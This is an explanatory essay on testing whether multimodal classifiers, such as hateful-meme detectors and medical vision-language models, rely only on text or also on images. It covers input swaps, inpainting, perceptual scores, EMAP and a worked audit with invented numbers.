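Suppose a classifier gives a meme a score of .90 for "hateful". The score falls to .60 when the caption is replaced with nonsense, to .35 when only the empty caption box is left, and to .30 when the box is removed too. Of the .60 that the caption and box add, .30 comes from the particular words, .25 from the presence of lettering and .05 from the box. An attribution map could assign all .60 to the caption region without showing this division.

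Published results show that the effect of some of these edits depends on the classifier. When Lee and colleagues translated misleading class names into Korean, Chinese and Spanish, two specialised detectors called far fewer real images fake. Spanish uses the same alphabet as English, so the change of script can't fully explain the drop. The position of the text mattered less. Averaged over the same kind of detectors, misleading text succeeded 34% to 38% of the time in each of six positions. The Fisher vector classifier that relied on a copyright tag in horse photographs may have been more sensitive to position, because it used separate statistics for different parts of the image.

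These tests assume that the model can read the edited lettering as well as the original, which isn't always true even for recent models. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues superimposed two texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read the shaded text correctly in 96% of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text correctly 80% to 99.7% of the time, but none exceeded 1% on the shaded text. When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text correctly at least 94% of the time.

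The two texts occupied the same place, so a map that highlighted the area would not have shown which one a model was using. The result also means that changing the typeface or image size can make a word unreadable to a model when people can still read it. If the model can answer questions, the auditor can ask it to transcribe the edited caption. If it outputs only class scores, the auditor has to vary the words while keeping the typeface, size and colour fixed.

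## Which changes to the input can settle the question?

Swapping the picture while keeping the text is the most direct test of whether a classifier relies only on the text. If the score changes by more than the editing itself could cause, the classifier doesn't rely only on the text. If hundreds of swaps change nothing, an auditor can put an upper limit on how often the picture matters. The auditor can investigate related questions by removing the text, removing the picture or making the two conflict.

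### Four changes to a meme

To remove burned-in text, an auditor needs an inpainting program, which fills a region with plausible content based on its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

1. A text detector outlines the letters, and the auditor widens the outline by a few pixels, because faint edges can leave a word readable.
2. The inpainting program fills the outlined area.
3. The text detector runs again to check that no readable letters remain.
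4. The auditor compares the classifier's score for the edited image with its score for the original.

If the classifier also receives the caption as words, the auditor has to delete those too.

To remove the picture, the auditor keeps the letters and replaces everything else with a neutral background. If the model takes text and image as separate inputs, the auditor supplies a blank or average image instead.

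Swapping captions between memes is easy when the text and picture are separate inputs. When the text is part of the image, the auditor first removes the captions from two memes, then draws each caption on the other photograph in its original typeface, size and position. It also helps to draw each caption back on its own photograph. Comparing these redrawn copies with the originals shows how much the editing alone changes the score. The redrawn copies are also a fairer baseline than the originals for the swapped memes, which have been edited in the same way.

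A conflict test is a swap that combines text and a photograph from images with different labels, such as a caption from a hateful meme and a photograph from a harmless one. The auditor checks whether the classifier's decision follows the caption or the photograph.

| Change | If the score changes | If the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text | The classifier uses the text or reacts to the edit | The picture may supply the same information |
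| Remove the picture | The classifier uses the picture or reacts to the blank | A different picture might still matter |
| Swap the text | The output depends on the text | The new caption may count the same as the old one |
| Swap the picture | The output depends on the picture | Pictures that the auditor didn't try might matter |

Amit and colleagues divide tests that change the input into deletion, which suppresses an input, and contradiction, which supplies a misleading one. They object that a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether an input is informative by itself or only in combination with the other. That distinction doesn't matter when testing whether a classifier relies only on the text, because an effect from the picture, either by itself or in combination with the text, would show that it doesn't.

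Deleting an input and contradicting it can give different results. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, point out that a model may cope well when an input is missing yet fail when the same input is misleading. They tested ten models that accept video, sound and text. Each example showed one thing, such as a barking dog, in all three forms, and they replaced every possible combination of the three with material about something else. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points, although the video and sound still matched the right answer. Replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing only the sound had very little effect.

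In most datasets, a result like this could mean that the text contains more information. Al Nazi and colleagues addressed this by checking that people could identify the subject about equally well from each form alone, with success rates of 93% to 95%. But a dog may still be easier for models to recognise in a sentence than in a video, so the result doesn't show that models favour text when they can recognise the subject equally well in both.

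A classifier can also use the photograph even if its decision matches the text whenever the two conflict. Suppose a hateful caption adds 3 to the log-odds of "hateful" and a harmless one subtracts 3, while the photograph adds or subtracts 1. With either caption, swapping the photograph never changes the decision. But with the hateful caption, replacing a hateful photograph with a harmless one lowers the probability of "hateful" from .98 to .88. With a neutral caption, which adds nothing, the photograph determines the decision. This is another reason to record scores as well as decisions, and to include some neutral captions.

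### Permuting the pictures across a dataset

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned the swap into a measure for a whole test set. To measure reliance on pictures, their software gives each example a picture drawn at random from the test set, repeats this five times and calculates

perceptual score = accuracy with the original pictures − average accuracy with random pictures

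The team then divides the result by the model's accuracy to compare models with different accuracies. To compare different tasks, it instead divides by the difference between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

LXMERT answered 69.0% of questions about photographs correctly with the right photographs and 36.5% with random ones. It clearly used the photographs, since it lost 32.5 points, or 47% of its original accuracy, without the right ones. By contrast, a model called CSS answered 83.1% of the yes/no questions in VQA-CP correctly with the right photographs and 82.5% with random ones. VQA-CP is a benchmark on which the common answers differ between training and test questions.

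Gat and colleagues found that "yes" was never the right answer to questions beginning with "has" in the original training data, but was usually right in the test. CSS adds altered training examples, which happened to balance the "yes" and "no" answers, and the model trained with it then answered "yes" to every test question of this kind. The team trained an older model on data with the same balance of answers, without altering any photographs or questions. Its overall accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.9% for CSS. CSS's improvement seems to have come from the frequency of the answers, not from better use of the photographs.

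Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, so a perceptual score near zero still doesn't establish exclusive reliance. If using random photographs had corrected all of CSS's mistakes on the yes/no questions and made about as many correct answers wrong, roughly a third of its answers would have changed. That is very unlikely here, but an auditor can rule it out by counting changed answers instead of comparing accuracies.

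*SHAPE* (2022) identifies a more plausible way for effects to cancel. The random replacement picture sometimes comes from the same class as the original and sometimes from another, and the two kinds of swap can change accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose that swaps within a class raise accuracy from 70% to 74% and swaps between classes lower it to 66%. If the two are equally common, the perceptual score is zero. Reporting the score separately for each kind of swap shows both effects.

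### EMAP and the table of all pairings

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a method called EMAP to find out whether a model's accuracy depends on interactions between text and picture. The software runs the model on every text in a test set with every picture. For N examples this takes N² runs. It then replaces the score of each original pair with

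EMAP score = average for this text over all pictures + average for this picture over all texts − average over all pairs

Hessel and Lee prove that their method finds the sum of a text score and a picture score closest to the model's outputs, measured by squared error. If accuracy falls when these sums replace the model's outputs, the model was using interactions between the text and the picture to get answers right.

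The skunk and the roses make a small example. The scores below are invented, and a positive score means "hateful".

| Caption | Skunk | Roses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| A plain fact about skunks | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

For the insult on the skunk, the EMAP score is 0 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The other three scores are −1.5, −1.5 and −4.5, so all four decisions stay the same. EMAP has removed the interaction without affecting accuracy, even though replacing the skunk with roses reverses the original classifier's decision. This isn't a rare exception. With one yes/no feature in the text and one in the picture, there are 16 possible rules, and Hessel and Lee note that a sum of separate scores can reproduce 14 of them. (Such sums do much worse when the rules involve more features.)

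On two benchmarks that require combining a question with a photograph, EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. But on six of seven tasks using social media posts, EMAP made essentially no difference to the performance of the best model Hessel and Lee could train. On the seventh, the F1 score fell by 2.4 points. On the other six, the model and its EMAP version chose the same label more than 95% of the time on average, about as often as two copies of the model trained from different random starting points agreed.

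Despite these results, the models may have used the images as well as the text. On one set of Twitter posts labelled by sentiment, a text-only model was 73.1% accurate and an image-only model 67.2%. The best multimodal model reached 80.9%, and its EMAP version 80.7%. The multimodal model apparently gained from having both inputs, but not from any interaction between them.

The table of all pairings is more useful for testing exclusive reliance than the EMAP score. Each row pairs one caption with every picture, so a classifier that relies only on the text must give the same score across each row. In the example, the scores in the first row range from 3 to −3. An auditor can report the typical range within a row alongside the typical range within a column. The column range shows how much the caption matters.

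Filling in the full table for 500 memes takes 250,000 runs, 249,500 of which use pairings that don't occur in the data. When a test set is too large for this, Hessel and Lee recommend repeating the calculation on random samples of about 500 examples.

### Why an equally accurate text-only model proves little

Comparing a classifier with a text-only model is simpler than editing images, but Hessel and Lee consider such comparisons only indirect evidence. Small differences in accuracy can come from training settings, the random starting point or the number of models the researchers tried.

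Equally accurate models can also disagree often. If two binary classifiers are each right 80% of the time but never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 40% of inputs. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model that exploits the name of the medical finding can score as well as one that reads the scan, and no standard benchmark separates the two.

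An experiment by Gat and colleagues shows how a text-only comparison can mislead. In the SocialIQ test, a model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. A model given all three was right 67.4% of the time. A model given only the proposed answer did slightly better, at 68.7%, mainly because correct answers tended to sound positive. Even a ready-made program that detects positive and negative wording scored 66.7% without any training on this task.

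The videos had some effect on the full model, although these figures alone might suggest that it ignored them. Giving it random videos lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, even though a model without videos did better than the full model. The full model relied mostly on the proposed answers, and random answers lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points, to the level of always giving the most common response.

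### Edits that look like nothing in the training data

Any of these tests can fail because the classifier reacts to the edit itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. As they blacked out more patches, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

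ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original subject. A caption can easily cover that much of a meme. If an auditor covers the caption with a black bar and the score changes, the bar itself may have caused the change.

The same problem affects attribution methods that replace parts of the image. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for the same network with eight different fill colours, and the most important regions agreed hardly more often than random selections would. They also ran a common test of a map's quality, which removes the regions the map ranks highest. For ResNet-50, removing regions ranked by a random map changed the predictions about as fast as removing those ranked by the network's own LIME map, so the test didn't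 distinguish the two maps.

One remedy is to leave the region out instead of painting over it. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each as a token with a recorded position, so the software can drop the tokens for a region. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with tokens dropped usually kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing, and otherwise tended to choose a related class. The method has limits in a text audit because a patch at the edge of a caption contains both letters and picture, and the gap in the recorded positions could still reveal where the caption was.

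Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 need a complete image. Training them with half the patches blacked out at random made them much less sensitive to masks, but an auditor who retrains a classifier is no longer testing the original one.

A control edit works with any classifier. The auditor removes an area of the picture with the same size and shape as the text region, using the same method, and subtracts its effect:

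effect of the text = drop after removing the text − drop after removing an equal area of the picture

Suppose removing a caption lowers the score by .50. If removing an equal-sized strip of the photograph lowers it by .04, the caption is clearly important. If removing the strip lowers it by .40, the edit itself may account for most of the change, or the strip may have covered something the classifier uses. Trying several strips, including some with only background, helps separate these explanations. The chest X-ray audit uses a similar control, covering the relevant part of a scan in one test and an irrelevant part in another. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random X-ray patches for the same purpose.

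It also helps to use several kinds of replacement, such as inpainting, blurring, an average colour and another photograph, because they are unlikely to have the same side effects. A conclusion that holds for all of them is much safer than one that depends on a black rectangle. The counterfactual search by Hasić and colleagues is another source of realistic replacements.

Swapping pictures between memes avoids visible masks but creates implausible pairs, such as a joke about office work on a photograph of a shark. In the notation of *SHAPE*, permuting the pictures produces a dataset in which each text keeps its label but the picture is independent of both. A model may respond to the mismatch in a way it never would on real memes.

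If the score stays the same even for absurd pairs, the case for exclusive reliance becomes stronger, because such pairs give the picture ample chance to affect the score. If the score changes, the output does depend on the picture, but perhaps only for inputs that nobody will post. To find out, the auditor can repeat the test with plausible pairs, either by swapping photographs between memes on the same subject or by using benign confounders like the ones in Facebook's dataset.

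### What swaps show about medical models

Medical questions are a useful test because doctors' notes and scans often contain overlapping information. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 945 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has an image, a question that may include details about the patient, and five possible answers. The model was right 63% of the time with both text and image, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. People who took the quiz averaged 49%.

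The model did as well without the image as with it when the question was long and informative, and as well without the text as with it when the question was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" On average, it scored 15 points higher with both inputs than with text alone. That gap may overstate the benefit of the images, because the model often refused to answer short questions without an image and the team counted refusals as mistakes.

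Buckley and colleagues then took the 348 cases that the model had solved from the image alone and added misleading text. A wrong suggestion from an invented colleague reduced accuracy from 100% to 27%, and an invented patient history that pointed to another disease reduced it to 6.8%. Some of the drop is probably unrelated to the text, because the team selected cases that the model had got right once, and the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question. But the model chose the colleague's answer 68% of the time, far more often than random variation would explain.

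This experiment shows that text can override an image the model can interpret. But the model doesn't always ignore images when text is present. In one case, it rejected the colleague's suggestion and correctly identified a type of birthmark from the photograph.

More recent models show a similar imbalance. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image but keeping the text had only a minor effect on most models. The accuracy of MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, fell from .76 to .72. Changing the text reduced performance far more in every group of models, including the leading commercial ones, although those were better at interpreting images alone. MedGemma's drop means that at least 4% of its answers changed, so even this model was not relying only on the text. The proportion could be higher, since some of the new images may have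 led the model to correct wrong answers.

An auditor should change only one thing at a time. Vu and Balloccu found that most of one model's improvement came from a sentence announcing a brain scan. If they had added the sentence and the scan together, they would have credited the scan with that improvement.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was .376 with the patients' records alone. Adding the sentence reduced the gap to .164, and also adding the scan and written measurements of brain regions reduced it only to .155. The sentence raised the probability of depression that the model assigned to both patients with depression and healthy participants.

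That shift could explain part of the large increase in F1. With records alone, the model's F1 was .15, which suggests that it rarely diagnosed depression. About 40% of the participants had depression, so a model that diagnosed it in everyone would have an F1 of .57 for that diagnosis. A model could therefore raise its F1 a lot by diagnosing depression more often, without getting any information from a scan.

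### An audit from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. The classifier labels memes as hateful or harmless. It receives captions only as pixels and labels 75% of each class correctly. The auditor has 500 memes, half of them hateful.

Before seeing any results, the auditor states the claim that the decision depends on the caption and that no replacement photograph from the same collection changes it. The auditor also decides that the score must move by more than .05 to count as a change.

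The next step is **locating the text**. A text detector outlines the captions, and the auditor checks a sample by eye. Some photographs contain shop signs, printed T-shirts or watermarks, so the auditor has to decide whether to count these as text. In this audit, only the added caption counts.

The auditor then computes maps with integrated gradients and occlusion, which work differently enough that they are less likely to produce the same error. The average text share is 71% with integrated gradients and 88% with occlusion. In nine memes, both methods also highlight the same politician's face.

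The fourth step is to **compare the maps with those of a control model** trained on memes with shuffled captions. The control model's text share is 66% with integrated gradients and 15% with occlusion. The classifier's integrated gradients figure is weak evidence, because the control model has no reason to use captions and gets almost the same figure. The classifier's occlusion figure supports the first half of the claim.

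The auditor can now give each meme a new caption in one test and a new photograph in another, both taken from memes of the opposite class. Redrawing the original captions on their own photographs changes 2 of the 500 decisions, so the editing itself has little effect. Swapping captions changes 310 decisions, and swapping photographs changes 15. The photograph swaps also move the score by more than 0.05 in another 70 memes without changing the decision.

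The classifier relies heavily on the captions but not exclusively. It would be wrong to call this "62% reliance on text" because 310 is 62% of 500. Even a classifier that used nothing but captions would not change its decision every time, because it sometimes makes the same decision about a hateful and a harmless caption. If it were right 75% of the time in both classes, the expected proportion of changes would be

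.75 × .75 + .25 × .25 = 62.5%

The caption swaps therefore changed about as many decisions as they would have for a classifier that relies only on text. With partners drawn at random from both classes, the swaps would change at most 50% of such a classifier's decisions on average.

The last step is to report the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 66% for caption swaps and 2% to 5% for photograph swaps. The report should also list the replacement methods and describe any differences between their results.

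Suppose another classifier had shown no changes in 300 independent photograph swaps. If a proportion p of all such swaps changed the decision, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − .05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. For zero changes in n swaps, 3 divided by n is a good approximation, and it takes about 3,000 swaps to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The swaps have to be independent. Ten photographs for each of 30 captions also make 300 swaps, but they provide less information because the results for one caption are likely to be similar.

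The bound applies only to memes and photographs like those in the sample, and only to the outcome the auditor counted, such as changed decisions or changes in the score. Random replacements can also miss rare features. If a hate symbol appears in one in 200 photographs, there is a 22% chance that none of 300 random replacements will include it.

An auditor can use attribution maps to choose which features to test and to find them in the image. In the example, the auditor tests the politician's face by pasting it into 100 harmless memes that the classifier had judged correctly, and the classifier then labels 38 of them "hateful". Pasting other people's faces into the same places changes only 3 labels, so the effect comes mainly from that politician's face and not from the editing.
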